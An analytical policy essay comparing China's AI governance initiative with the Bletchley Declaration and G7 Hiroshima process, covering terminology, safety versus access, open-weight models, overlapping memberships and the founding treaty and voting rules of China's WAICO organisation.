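Chinese usually uses the same word, anquan, for both safety and security. Zhao wants engineers to keep anquan for safety and use anbao for security. The paper opens with the UK's decision in February 2025 to rename its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, to stress national security and crime. The change of emphasis is obvious in English but is lost in Chinese if both names use anquan.

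Translators render the same Chinese word as either "safety" or "security". The American-commissioned translation of TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), a draft Chinese technical standard, uses "safety" in the title and gives "security" as a possible alternative in a footnote. The Chinese government's translators chose "security" for the initiative that same autumn.

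"Security" was probably the right translation of anquan in most of the six uses. "Data security", "social security" and the opening "vision of common, comprehensive, cooperative, and sustainable security" are all about security rather than safety. Two other uses pair anquan with development, as in "equal emphasis on development and security". That phrase comes straight after the opening vision, which concerns security between states, whereas "development and safety" would make it sound like a promise to balance access against safety. Only the wish for AI that is "more secure, reliable, controllable, and equitable" describes the technology itself, and "safer" would have worked just as well there.

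In the three points counted above as safety, China asks for testing, human control and action against terrorist misuse without using the word anquan. A word search would therefore miss the initiative's main safety clauses in Chinese as well as in English.

The bigger difficulty is how much the Chinese state includes under anquan. According to Sixth Tone, a Shanghai news site, researchers use the term for human control over AI, cybersecurity and "content security", which concerns what a system may say. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that the Party's political goals remain central to the state's approach, citing standards that the Cyberspace Administration of China released in March 2025. Open Forum's *'AI safety' also means protection from authoritarian abuse* goes further and accuses Beijing of putting the regime's security above human wellbeing.

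Counting safety in this wider sense would add point 2 (on sovereignty, public opinion and social order) and point 6 (on data). The Chinese total would rise to five of the eleven points and about a third of the words, well ahead of access. But that total would combine protecting people from AI with protecting the state from its critics, so it would no longer measure the same thing as the G7's eight actions. The narrower count is the fairer comparison, though it understates how much of the initiative a Chinese official might describe as being about anquan.

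### What published studies have counted

Published content analyses offer little to check these figures against. Researchers have coded many AI policy documents, but rarely these three. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2026) analyses 13 documents from the EU, the OECD, the G20, UNESCO, the UN and the Council of Europe, but none of the three texts. The team knew of no earlier systematic study of AI documents from supranational bodies covering 2018 to 2025. A legal researcher coded six documents by hand, and software that groups sentences by topic analysed all 13. The team drew 157 concepts from the two methods and arranged them under ten themes. Eight of the documents were from the EU, so the results lean towards European concerns.

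The largest of these samples, which is more useful as background, comes from *Pragmatic pluralism* (Turobov, Coyle and Harding, 2025) and contains 327 documents from the African Union, the G20, ASEAN (Southeast Asia) and APEC (the Pacific Rim). A language model did the first round of coding, and the researchers checked the quotations and developed the themes by hand. All four organisations gave priority to the same ten themes, which include the digital economy, education and skills, gender equality and climate, but not safety. China is therefore not alone in emphasising development, and by this measure the G7 code, with three-quarters of its words on safety, looks unusual.

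Qiu and Cheng (2026), in *Consensus and legitimation in global AI regulations*, studied 47 international documents and found a consensus on three principles: safety, human-centric AI and fairness. That consensus fits poorly with a simple split between safety texts and access texts, but it is weak evidence of the balance within any one document. Clare, Lu and colleagues (2025) looked for common ground between the United States and China in more than 40 policy and corporate documents from the two countries. They studied national practice, which may differ from what the same governments endorse at summits.

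The most promising way to measure this is with AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies run by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington. It holds both China's initiative and the G7's Guiding Principles. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) describes how a project at MIT scored more than 1,000 AGORA documents from 1 to 3 on how fully they cover each of 24 kinds of AI risk. A document needs several clear and specific sentences on a risk to count as covering it well, so much of the Chinese text would score poorly, since it often gives a subject a single clause. AGORA's own labels also need some care. Its entry for the initiative from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs classifies the text as applying mainly to the private sector, although most of the points address countries, and a second editor has not yet checked the entry's thematic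 tags.

Close reading can catch details that such scores would miss. *The Gender Code* (2025) found that neither the G7's principles nor its code explicitly mentions gender. China's point 7 names gender in its list of grounds for discrimination, which makes the Chinese text more specific about rights than the G7's on this one subject.

Small samples are a problem for any of these methods. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026), a study of African governments' AI documents, rejected automated topic modelling because its texts were too few and varied too much in length and type. This comparison has even fewer texts, only three. The study's coding scheme is more useful here than its sample, because it scores emphasis on development and attention to safety separately. A government can therefore score high on both, whereas in the familiar contrast between China and the West, more of one means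 less of the other.

### Do safety and access conflict?

Safety and access often overlap. Training officials in a poorer country to test AI systems gives that country more access and makes the systems safer. Point 11 of China's initiative covers capacity to govern AI as well as AI itself, and the Bletchley Declaration's sentence on capacity building could cover both. Turobov and colleagues found that the regional organisations use this kind of help to get members to comply, with support from peers in place of penalties.

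Safety and access can conflict over open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run. Point 4 of China's Initiative favours open-source release. The Bletchley Declaration takes no position on it but expresses concern about misuse, and anyone who downloads a model can misuse it.

The case for openness grew stronger in 2026. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), citing a Politico report, recounts that the US government ordered Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, to cut off foreign access to its latest models, then later reversed the order. A foreign hospital or ministry that had built a service on those models would have lost that service, but it could have kept running a model it had already downloaded. Advocates of open models also argue that they let outside researchers check developers' claims, spread the benefits of training runs that few countries can afford,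 and expose faults to more people who might fix them.

Quality is less of an objection than it was. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) reports that it ranked third on the Vals Index of AI models, behind two versions of Claude, and that it costs much less to run than the leading American models. Alibaba's Qwen models had been downloaded nearly a billion times.

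Downloads overstate access, however. Even at half a byte per parameter, Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.4 terabytes, and running them requires a rack of expensive chips. A university without that hardware can download the model but has to rent computers to use it. Zweifel-Keegan adds that open release passes the cost of computing to the user, that most open models come without their training data, and that countries adopting Chinese models may come to depend on Chinese hardware. These are good reasons to doubt promises of full independence, but having a model that no foreign government can switch off is still an advantage.

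Opponents of open release also start from the fact that nobody can take the model back. A company that finds people using its closed model to plan attacks can block them, retrain the model or withdraw it, but it can't do any of this to copies of an open model on other people's machines. Users who can modify a model can also train it to stop refusing dangerous requests. In 2025 Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards with its Claude Opus 4 model because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The safeguards included protecting the weights from theft, which would be pointless for a model that anyone could download. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), which looks for a middle path on open-weight models, cites Anthropic's announcement.

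That was a precaution, and it does not show that anyone had used a model in this way. A high place in a general ranking also does not prove that Kimi K3 could help build a weapon. But if open models stay this close to the best closed ones, safeguards on the closed models will protect less and less, because a determined attacker can use an open one instead.

The conflict also appears within individual texts. The G7 leaves developers free to publish their weights, yet asks them in action 2 to watch for misuse after release and act on it, which they can hardly do for copies they cannot see. China asks for open-source release in point 4, and in point 5 for AI that people can review, monitor and trace and that "always remains under human control". Outsiders can review an open model more easily than a closed one, but monitoring it is much harder, and no government can guarantee human control of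 every copy.

The risk of misuse from releasing weights matters little for most models, because they add little to what a criminal could already do. For the few most capable models, the misuse argument is somewhat stronger than the case for access, since a model wrongly withheld can be released later but one wrongly released cannot be recalled. All three texts could support testing a model before releasing its weights, and publishing it only if the tests find no serious danger. China's call for management by level of risk fits this approach as well as the G7's testing before deployment does. None of the texts sets the threshold for serious danger or gives a body the authority to apply it.

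Chinese agencies have discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether foreign users should be able to download the companies' model weights, according to a Financial Times report cited by Chatham House. The reported concern is the transfer of key data abroad, not misuse. If Beijing restricted downloads, foreign users would lose access despite the open-source clause in point 4, which does not bind the Chinese government or anyone else.

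## What the membership lists show about blocs

If joining WAICO counts as backing the Chinese initiative, at least 31 countries take part in more than one of the three initiatives, and Indonesia and Kenya take part in all three. Most of the 31 combine the Bletchley Declaration with support for the G7 process, which is expected because every G7 member went to Bletchley. Better evidence against blocs is that eight countries have joined both WAICO and the Friends Group, the voluntary group of governments that support the Hiroshima AI Process. However, none of WAICO's named members belongs to the G7 or the EU, and neither China nor Russia was in the Friends Group in October 2025.

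### Who belongs to what

The Bletchley list is the shortest. Twenty-eight countries and the EU endorsed the declaration in November 2023, and New Zealand joined them in October 2024. Britain decided whom to invite to the summit, so a country's absence from the list is weak evidence of its views.

The core members of the G7 process are the seven G7 countries and the EU. Japan launched the wider Friends Group in May 2024. Combs (2024), in *UAE selected for Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group*, reported that the United Arab Emirates was joining 49 other countries. The *Latest Update on the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group and Partners’ Community* (2025), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, lists 57 countries and the EU as members as of October 2025. Of those 57 countries, 31 belonged to the G7 or the EU and 26 to neither.

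*Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting*, from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, puts the total at 66 by March 2026, when the group met in Tokyo. Japan includes the EU in that figure, whereas Cambodia's Ministry of Post and Telecommunications counts 66 members plus the EU. On Japan's count, eight members joined after October. Two of them must be Peru and Switzerland, because both sent ministers to Tokyo and Brazil was the only observer. The identities of the other six are unclear.

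China's initiative never had signatories, so the closest substitute is WAICO's membership. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, called the organisation a "natural development" of the 2023 initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Membership is still an imperfect measure of support for the initiative, because a government could welcome the 2023 text but see no need for a new organisation, or join for its training courses and care little about the text.

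Representatives of 29 countries signed WAICO's founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Eight more countries (Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam) signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). SESEC, a European project that follows standards work in China, lists all 37 in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. Xinhua reported that by 9 November China's foreign ministry was giving the total as 38, but the ministry's spokesman did not name the extra member, so the counts below leave it out.

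SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that the 37 countries cover nearly half of the world's territory and population. The population share looks somewhat high, since the countries have roughly 3.3 billion people, about two-fifths of the world total, including 1.4 billion in China.

Another possible substitute is the group of friends on AI capacity building that China and Zambia launched at the UN in December 2024. It is a poor one because such groups are informal and support for capacity building is too widespread to sort countries into camps. In July 2024 the General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on AI capacity building with 145 co-sponsors, including the G7 countries, according to *AI Diplomacy* by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. An American resolution on safe AI had 123 co-sponsors in March, including China.

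### Where the lists overlap

The table sorts 92 countries by the groupings they belong to. It uses the Bletchley list with New Zealand, the Friends Group list of October 2025 with Peru and Switzerland added, and SESEC's list for WAICO. It leaves out the EU, which belongs to the first two groupings.

| Groupings | Number | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 2 | Indonesia, Kenya |
| WAICO and Friends Group | 6 | Brunei, Cambodia, Laos, Malaysia, Serbia, Vietnam |
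| WAICO and Bletchley | 2 | Brazil, China |
| Bletchley and Friends Group | 21 | Australia, Canada, Chile, France, Germany, India, Ireland, Israel, Italy, Japan, Netherlands, New Zealand, Nigeria, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, Switzerland, Türkiye, United Arab Emirates, United Kingdom, United States |
| WAICO only | 27 | Algeria, Belarus, Cameroon, Congo (Brazzaville), Cuba, Dominica, Ethiopia, Georgia, Iran, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Lesotho, Mozambique, Myanmar, Nicaragua, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Senegal, South Africa, Sudan, Tajikistan, Tanzania, Togo, Uzbekistan, Venezuela, Zambia |
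| Friends Group only | 30 | Argentina, Colombia, Costa Rica, Egypt, Iceland, Mexico, Norway, Peru, Thailand and 21 EU members |
| Bletchley only | 4 | Philippines, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Ukraine |

WAICO therefore shares eight members with the Friends Group and four with Bletchley. The overlap with the Friends Group could be as high as 15 if all six unidentified Friends belong to WAICO and WAICO's 38th member is already a Friend.

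Six of the eight countries in both WAICO and the Friends Group are in Southeast Asia. Myanmar is the only country there that has joined WAICO but not the Friends Group, while Singapore and Thailand have joined the Friends Group but not WAICO. Latin America and the Caribbean look more divided. Six countries in the region support the G7 process, five have joined WAICO, and none has done both. In Africa, WAICO has 13 named members and the Friends Group had three in October 2025. Kenya is the only African country in both.

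### How exclusive the groupings are

WAICO has 37 named members and the Friends Group has more, but they share only eight. G7 and EU countries make up nearly half of the Friends Group, and none of them is in WAICO. Among the 162 UN members outside the G7 and the EU, Friends Group members joined WAICO at a higher rate than other countries. Eight of the 26 that were in the Friends Group in October 2025 went on to join WAICO (31%), compared with 29 of the 136 that were not (21%).

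On these figures, backing the G7 process did not make a country less likely to join China's organisation, WAICO. The numbers are too small to show that it made a country more likely to join, and the gap nearly disappears if none of the six unidentified Friends is in WAICO. Southeast Asia also strongly affects the result. Still, if either side had enforced exclusive membership, almost no Friends should be in WAICO.

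The order of events also suggests that neither Japan nor China made countries choose between the two groups. All eight countries that belong to both were in the Friends Group before WAICO existed, and Indonesia and Malaysia had joined it only after its first in-person meeting in February 2025. Eight foreign governments sent ministers to the Tokyo meeting in March 2026, where the Malaysian and Cambodian ministers gave the keynote speeches. Four of those governments, Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos and Malaysia, signed the WAICO agreement four months later.

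The word "bloc" describes the leading members of each grouping better than the rest. WAICO has no G7 members, and the only list that includes both China and the G7 is Bletchley's, from 2023. Some governments belong to both the Friends Group and WAICO, but so far none of them leads either one.

### Why some governments join both

Governments mostly explain their membership in terms of practical cooperation, without mentioning the rival grouping. Cambodia's ministry reported that its minister used the Tokyo trip to discuss digital infrastructure, cybersecurity and training with his Japanese counterpart, under a memorandum signed in January. In *Uzbekistan Becomes a Founding Member of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026), Uzbekistan's Ministry of Justice describes WAICO as a way to strengthen international cooperation on AI. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart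 Tokayev, went further, praising China's leadership and saying WAICO could become a leading institution in global AI, though he was speaking as a guest in Shanghai and the account comes from Chinese state media.

Both sides offer help that poorer countries want. Xi promised developing countries 5,000 AI training places over five years, according to *China's WAICO and the Contest to Shape the Global AI Order* in India's World. At the Tokyo meeting, the World Bank announced an AI academy for countries in the Global South. A ministry short of trained staff has good reason to accept both. Governments may also join both groups in case the United States or China restricts access to its models, but they have not given that reason in these statements.

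Japan has also been courting some of the same countries as China. In March 2026 its foreign ministry brought over AI officials from Brazil, Cambodia, Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Thailand and Vietnam. Five of the seven had joined WAICO by the end of July. Japan and the five Central Asian states agreed in December 2025 to strengthen cooperation through the Hiroshima AI Process, according to the Japanese foreign ministry's *Central Asia-Japan Partnership for AI Cooperation*. Seven months later, all of them except Turkmenistan signed the WAICO agreement. None of the five Central Asian states was in the Friends Group in October 2025, so they don't count towards the eight, but the four that signed are working with both sides.

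Japan's foreign ministry lists "the global expansion of Japan’s AI business" among the aims of its AI diplomacy. Because Japan wants customers, it has little reason to turn away a country for also dealing with China.

### Why others stay out

India endorsed the Bletchley Declaration and belongs to the Friends Group, but it did not join WAICO. It sent a delegation to the Shanghai conference at the level of joint secretary, a senior civil servant rather than a minister. According to India's World, India stayed out of WAICO because of worries about Chinese influence in critical technologies and the state of its relations with China. Outlook Business' *China's New AI Governance Body Explained* likewise weighs the benefit of a seat in the discussions against the tensions with Beijing. Neither quotes an Indian official on the decision, so these are plausible explanations from commentators.

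India is the only founding member of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, to have stayed out of WAICO. Egypt and the United Arab Emirates, which joined BRICS later, are also missing from WAICO's named members, and both are in the Friends Group. India's World reports that Indian companies are already turning to Chinese open-weight models to cut costs, and some startups begin on American models and switch to Chinese ones later, so India's absence is not a rejection of Chinese AI as such.

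Thailand has kept closer to China, though it was not among the 37 countries that had signed by the end of July. At the opening of the Shanghai conference, its prime minister, Anutin Charnvirakul, praised China's role in AI and said Thailand was ready to work with it, according to Thailand's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026).

Brazil is in roughly the opposite position. Forum Macao's *Brazil and China among founding members of international organisation for AI co-operation* (2026) confirms that it is a founding member of WAICO, but it took part in the Friends Group's Tokyo meeting only as an observer. The meeting took place in the same week as the Japanese foreign ministry's visit programme, which included Brazilian officials. Brazil may have attended because those officials were already in Japan, so its presence is weak evidence that it planned to join.

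According to SESEC, WAICO claims that any state can join. If so, the G7 countries are outside it by choice. The American absence is the easiest to explain. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, said at the New Delhi summit in early 2026, "We want to make sure the world uses the American AI stack", meaning everything from chips upwards. WAICO plans to promote technological cooperation and support open-source AI, which would probably help Chinese models to spread. Japan's foreign ministry says that AI "now directly influences national power", which is another reason not to strengthen an organisation based in Shanghai. Neither statement mentions WAICO, so connecting them to the two countries' absence is an inference.

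Some of WAICO's members had less choice. Russia, Iran and Belarus are under heavy Western sanctions, and the G7 seems unlikely to offer them help with advanced technology.

About half of the UN's members appear on none of the lists, but their absence is weak evidence that they refused to join. Most were not invited to Bletchley, WAICO is only a few months old, and a small government may not have officials to spare for another set of meetings on AI.

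### What joining commits a government to

Joining the Friends Group commits a government to very little. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications defines it as a voluntary framework for countries that support the "spirit" of the Hiroshima process, a looser requirement than following the code of conduct. The Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group (2026) describes all the work in its action plan for the year as voluntary and names only Egypt, Japan, Singapore and Thailand as leading any of it. Just over half of the 66 members attended the Tokyo meeting.

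The Bletchley Declaration was not binding, and endorsing it did not commit a government to sign the statements of later summits. The United States and Britain endorsed it, then declined to sign the Paris summit's statement in February 2025.

WAICO should be different because it rests on a treaty, but so far most of its members have only signed. A government signs to show that it intends to join, and accepts the treaty as binding only when it ratifies. China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026), and the foreign ministry said that China was the first country to do so. The 29 "founding members" of July were therefore signatories that had not yet ratified.

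The rank of the signatories also varied. Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan sent deputy prime ministers to the July ceremony, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Two weeks later Iran and Sudan signed through their ambassadors in Beijing, and Vietnam through its chargé d'affaires, the diplomat who runs an embassy when there is no ambassador. This could mean that Vietnam wanted to join without much publicity, although embassies often sign agreements for convenience. Whatever the signatory's rank, a state that ratifies will be bound by WAICO's founding agreement and not by the eleven points of 2023.

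## What China's initiative has led to: UN resolutions and a treaty organisation

China issued its eleven points in October 2023, and the treaty founding WAICO was signed 33 months later. In between, Chinese diplomats got a resolution adopted by the UN General Assembly and published an action plan, neither of which is binding. The treaty will bind the states that ratify it once three have done so. In early December 2026, China's was the only ratification on public record.

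### The 2024 resolution and the 2025 action plan

On 1 July 2024 the General Assembly adopted China's resolution, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence*, without a vote. The resolution builds on the last of the initiative's eleven points, about help for developing countries. Governments agreed to encourage training, technical assistance and knowledge sharing, and to promote a fair, open and non-discriminatory business environment for AI, but they set aside no money for any of this.

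The G7 countries co-sponsored the resolution. Its term "non-discriminatory" is a milder version of China's complaint about "exclusive groups". The United States could co-sponsor a resolution containing the term and keep its chip controls, which it defends on national security grounds, while China could still cite the term against them.

In his commentary on the WAICO agreement, Magliveras, a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, finds little of real substance in the UN's initiatives on AI regulation and notes that nobody there is discussing a treaty. This criticism is harsh on the resolutions, which were never meant to regulate AI, but it helps explain why a government that wanted an organisation with members and a budget might have looked outside the UN.

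On 26 July 2025, at the annual World AI Conference in Shanghai, China released a thirteen-point plan, available in Xinhua's *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The plan opens by describing AI as an "international public good". The first point is general, and the rest cover innovation, industrial use, digital infrastructure, open ecosystems, data, energy, technical standards, government use of AI, safety, the UN's Global Digital Compact, capacity building, and a role for companies and researchers.

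Much of that list is industrial policy. Energy use and data supply now have a point each, which they did not in 2023. Only one of the thirteen points is mainly about safety, compared with three of eleven in the original initiative. But that point is more detailed than any of the earlier three, with proposals for risk assessment, testing, and sharing information about threats, so the smaller share is weak evidence that Beijing had lost interest in safety.

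The Chinese government proposed a global AI cooperation organisation on the same day, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026). Xi promoted the idea that November at a summit of Pacific Rim leaders in South Korea. By June 2026 officials were describing the preparations at a press conference in Beijing, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). The press conference was about a government white paper on making global governance "more just and equitable", a subject much wider than AI. Beijing was therefore presenting the organisation as part of its general case for changing how international institutions work.

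### One ratification out of three

Foreign minister Wang Yi signed the agreement for China on 16 July 2026, just under a year after the proposal, which is quick for a new treaty organisation. Magliveras reports that under Article 15 the agreement needs only three ratifications to enter into force, although China now counts 38 countries as founding members. This low threshold suggests that the sponsors wanted to keep moving quickly.

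China was the first to approve the agreement. On 6 November the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which acts for China's legislature between its annual sessions, approved it in a one-sentence decision published by Beijing Daily. Three days later the foreign ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, called this a sign of China's commitment to the preparatory work, according to Yicai, a Shanghai business news outlet. Guo also promised to keep working to make WAICO a functioning body, which implies that it was not yet one.

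No second government appears to have announced a ratification by early December. The organisation needs three to come into being, so Chinese state media would have good reason to publicise the second and third. A government could still have ratified without attracting attention, but the threshold has probably not been reached.

Until then WAICO has signatories but no members in the legal sense, and its governing Council has no legal basis to take decisions. Announcements have tended not to make this clear. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a regional communications body made up mostly of former Soviet states, announced the day after the ceremony that WAICO "currently has 29 member states". The Kazakhstani newspaper Ak Zhaiyk reported that President Tokayev had offered to host its first meeting in Astana. Three countries would have to ratify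 before that meeting could be a formal session of the Council.

Four and a half months is a short time for a parliament to consider a treaty, so the lack of further ratifications does not yet suggest that governments are having second thoughts. It would if there were still only one or two ratifications in late 2027.

### Purposes and civilian scope

According to Magliveras's summary, Article 2 gives WAICO four purposes: to develop and apply AI in a human-centric way and make it available to all; to expand international cooperation in an "open, fair, just and non-discriminatory environment"; to narrow the gap between countries in access to AI; and to address AI's risks together. Most of this concerns access and cooperation, as did most of the 2024 resolution. The treaty, which no G7 country has signed, also retains the resolution's language on non-discrimination.

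The agreement's guiding principle appears in two English versions. Magliveras uses "human-centric", while China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs uses "people-centered", the Party's usual phrase. The choice can affect whether a reader sees the treaty's language as closer to the G7's or to China's.

Article 3 limits WAICO to civilian AI, making it narrower than the 2023 Chinese initiative it grew out of, which had a clause on military restraint. The limit makes joining easier for governments that don't want to discuss their armed forces in Shanghai. It will be hard to apply, because a model that finds software flaws is as useful to a military hacking unit as it is to a hospital's security team.

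The same article lists what the organisation will do:

- run a platform that matches supply and demand among members;
- help with capacity building;
- coordinate members' AI strategies, rules and technical standards, including work on interoperability;
- support scientific cooperation and open-source AI;
- promote global governance in step with the UN's work;
- cooperate with other international organisations.

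Nothing on the list involves testing models, inspecting developers or checking whether members keep their promises. In 2023 China called for a testing system based on levels of risk, but WAICO has no explicit mandate to run one. The Council could perhaps decide that testing falls under the fourth purpose, on risk.

Magliveras suggests that WAICO might produce binding rules on AI without a new treaty, and that the UN would then find it hard to exclude the organisation from its deliberations. The functions he describes give little support for this, since coordinating, building consensus and sharing good practice are what a forum does. States that wanted a regulator would normally say so and specify which decisions bind members.

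### Council, Secretariat and money

Article 5 creates two organs, a Council and a Secretariat, and the Council can add subsidiary bodies. Every member has a seat on the Council, which makes decisions at an annual plenary session and elects a chairperson "with due regard to equitable geographical distribution". Magliveras notes that the agreement does not define the chairperson's powers. He expects the Council to settle them in its rules of procedure.

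The Secretariat could matter as much as the Council, because a council that meets once a year depends on permanent staff to draft its papers, prepare its budget and propose its programme. WAICO's headquarters will be in Shanghai, though many international organisations are based in powerful countries without being controlled by them. The nationality of the senior staff, and who pays them, will be better evidence of China's influence than the voting rules.

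Article 9 requires members to pay annual contributions. The Council sets the scale, starting from the classes members already belong to in the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency that coordinates international mail. The postal union has ten classes and an extra one for the least developed countries. WAICO may also consider a member's level of development and ability to pay. Magliveras finds the choice of model puzzling. One practical attraction is that the founders did not have to negotiate a scale from scratch, and the existing one already includes a bottom class for the poorest members.

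WAICO can also accept money from other governments, international organisations, companies and individuals, and keep "lawful revenue generated from cooperative projects", which Magliveras takes to mean fees for services. The Council must approve outside contributions, and they must not distort the organisation's purposes. Suppose a Chinese AI company offered to pay for a training centre that taught officials to use its models. The centre would serve the purpose of wider access but also win the company customers, and the Council would have to judge whether this commercial benefit distorted that purpose. If members' dues turn out to be low, the Council will often face such offers and have good reason to accept them.

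### Joining and leaving

Article 10 opens membership to all states and sets no criteria, but the Council must approve each application. Magliveras expects some states never to apply, including the EU countries, which already have binding AI rules. Politics is more likely than those rules to keep the EU countries out. Nothing in the purposes or functions he lists would require a member to give up its domestic law, and Brazil and Kenya signed while also endorsing the Bletchley Declaration.

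A member can leave under Article 17 by giving at least a year's written notice, and must still meet obligations it has already incurred, including unpaid contributions. A government therefore can't leave immediately after losing an important vote. But a year's notice is a small obstacle, and WAICO will have trouble keeping members that feel ignored.

### How many votes a decision takes

The Council is supposed to decide by consensus. Under Article 7, if consensus "cannot be reached after every effort has been exhausted", a proposal passes with the votes of two-thirds of the members "present and voting". At least two-thirds of all member states must attend for the session to count.

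If all 38 founding countries ratified, the two-thirds quorum would be 26. If exactly 26 attended and all voted, a two-thirds majority would be 18, so fewer than half the members could decide for all 38.

Magliveras did the same calculation for the 29 original signatories and got 13 votes, which is one too few. Two-thirds of 29 is 19.3, so the quorum is 20. Two-thirds of 20 is 13.3, so a proposal needs 14 votes. Rounding the quorum down to 19 would give the published figure of 13.

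Thirteen votes would be enough if one of the 20 abstained. In the UN General Assembly, "present and voting" covers only members who vote yes or no, so a country that abstains counts towards the quorum but is left out when the majority is calculated. WAICO's Council has not yet adopted its own rules of procedure. If it follows UN practice, every few abstentions will lower the number of votes required, as the table shows.

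| Members | Quorum | Attending | Abstaining | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | 26 | 38 | 0 | 26 |
| 38 | 26 | 26 | 0 | 18 |
| 38 | 26 | 26 | 5 | 14 |
| 38 | 26 | 26 | 11 | 10 |
| 29 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 14 |
| 29 | 20 | 20 | 1 | 13 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Abstentions are likely to be common, because a small state that depends on Chinese or American loans may prefer not to take sides in public. Each abstention makes it easier for the more committed members to get their way. In the fourth row, ten of the 38 countries are enough to do so.

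China has no veto under these rules. If all 38 members voted, it would need 12 allies to block a proposal and 25 to pass one. It will have to exert influence through persuasion, money and the Secretariat.

If the organisation starts with three members, its quorum will be two, and Magliveras warns that a single vote in favour could then carry a decision. This is true only if the other member present abstains. If both vote, a two-thirds majority requires both to agree. He is right, though, that an organisation meant for the whole world could begin as an arrangement between two or three governments, which is the larger problem. Under the rules, the two members other than China could even take decisions in its absence.

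Nobody expects that to happen, but the first Council's decisions could last. It would have to adopt the rules of procedure and financial regulations, elect a chairperson and set the scale of contributions. Countries that ratified a year later would inherit these decisions and need a two-thirds majority to change them if consensus failed. Governments that signed in July to have a say in the rules therefore have a reason to ratify soon.

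### What China has delivered so far

China has made the fastest progress on its diplomatic promises. In 2023 it said it wanted more help for developing countries and a new international institution. Within three years it had a UN resolution on the help and a signed agreement for the institution. The practical help is much harder to verify.

Xi's pledge of 5,000 training places over five years, or 1,000 a year, is the easiest promise to measure. If all the places went to the 37 founding countries other than China, each would get about 27 a year. If they were spread across all of the well over a hundred developing countries, each would get fewer than ten on average. Twenty-seven trained officials could make a real difference to a small ministry in Laos or Lesotho but would have little effect in Indonesia.

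How much the pledge means also depends on what counts as a place, since a week of lectures in Shanghai and a two-year master's degree would each add one to the total. Guo said in November that WAICO would concentrate on practical cooperation and capacity building for the Global South, but he gave no figure for people trained so far. The pledge can't yet count as an achievement, though the missing figure isn't evidence of failure because the five years have barely begun.

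The other figures from Chinese sources measure attendance. The July 2026 conference drew officials from 102 countries and international organisations, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026). That figure combines the two, so the number of countries was presumably lower. The city also counted 1,568 experts, 432 of them foreign speakers. This attendance shows that China can bring relevant officials and experts together, which has some diplomatic value, but it doesn't show that anyone in a poorer country has gained access to AI as a result.

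### A voice for developing countries, or a channel for Chinese influence

Chinese officials have consistently given the same reason for wanting WAICO. Xi told the conference that it answers "the call of the Global South", and CGTN had given that reason a month earlier, along with bridging the digital divide. António Guterres gave this account some independent support in Shanghai, where Xinhua reported him saying that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies" and that "every nation needs a seat at the table".

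Guterres was a guest at the launch, and Xinhua chose which of his words to quote. In those quotes he supports wide participation in general, which the UN's own new panel and dialogue on AI are also meant to provide, but he doesn't endorse WAICO as the place where the rules should be written. Still, if he had seen the organisation as a threat to the UN's role, he could have stayed away or sent a deputy.

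Arindrajit Basu reads China's motives differently in *China's Pivot on Global AI*, which the Carnegie Endowment published on 21 May 2026. Basu is concerned that China is using its AI diplomacy to spread state-centred norms. Wang made a similar argument about the sovereignty clause in the 2023 text. Magliveras cites Basu's essay for the suggestion that China will use WAICO's work to influence UN discussions.

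Basu also wrote that developing countries had not backed the new body. Eight weeks later 29 countries signed, and by November the foreign ministry counted 38. The claim is no longer true of signatures, but it has more force as a point about commitment, since only China is known to have ratified. The concern about norms doesn't depend on how many countries have joined. If anything, a body that spread state-centred rules would be more worrying with 38 members than with none.

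The agreement gives critics fewer grounds for objection than the 2023 initiative did. Wang objected to the initiative's passages on sovereignty and obeying local law, and neither Magliveras nor the foreign ministry mentions such a clause in the agreement. Members have equal votes, so China can be outvoted. The critics' best evidence in the text is the function of coordinating "governance rules and technical standards". China has more AI regulations and more standards experts to contribute than any other signatory, and its drafts would often be the only ones available. It is impossible to judge whether that leads to state-centred rules until the Council has adopted some.

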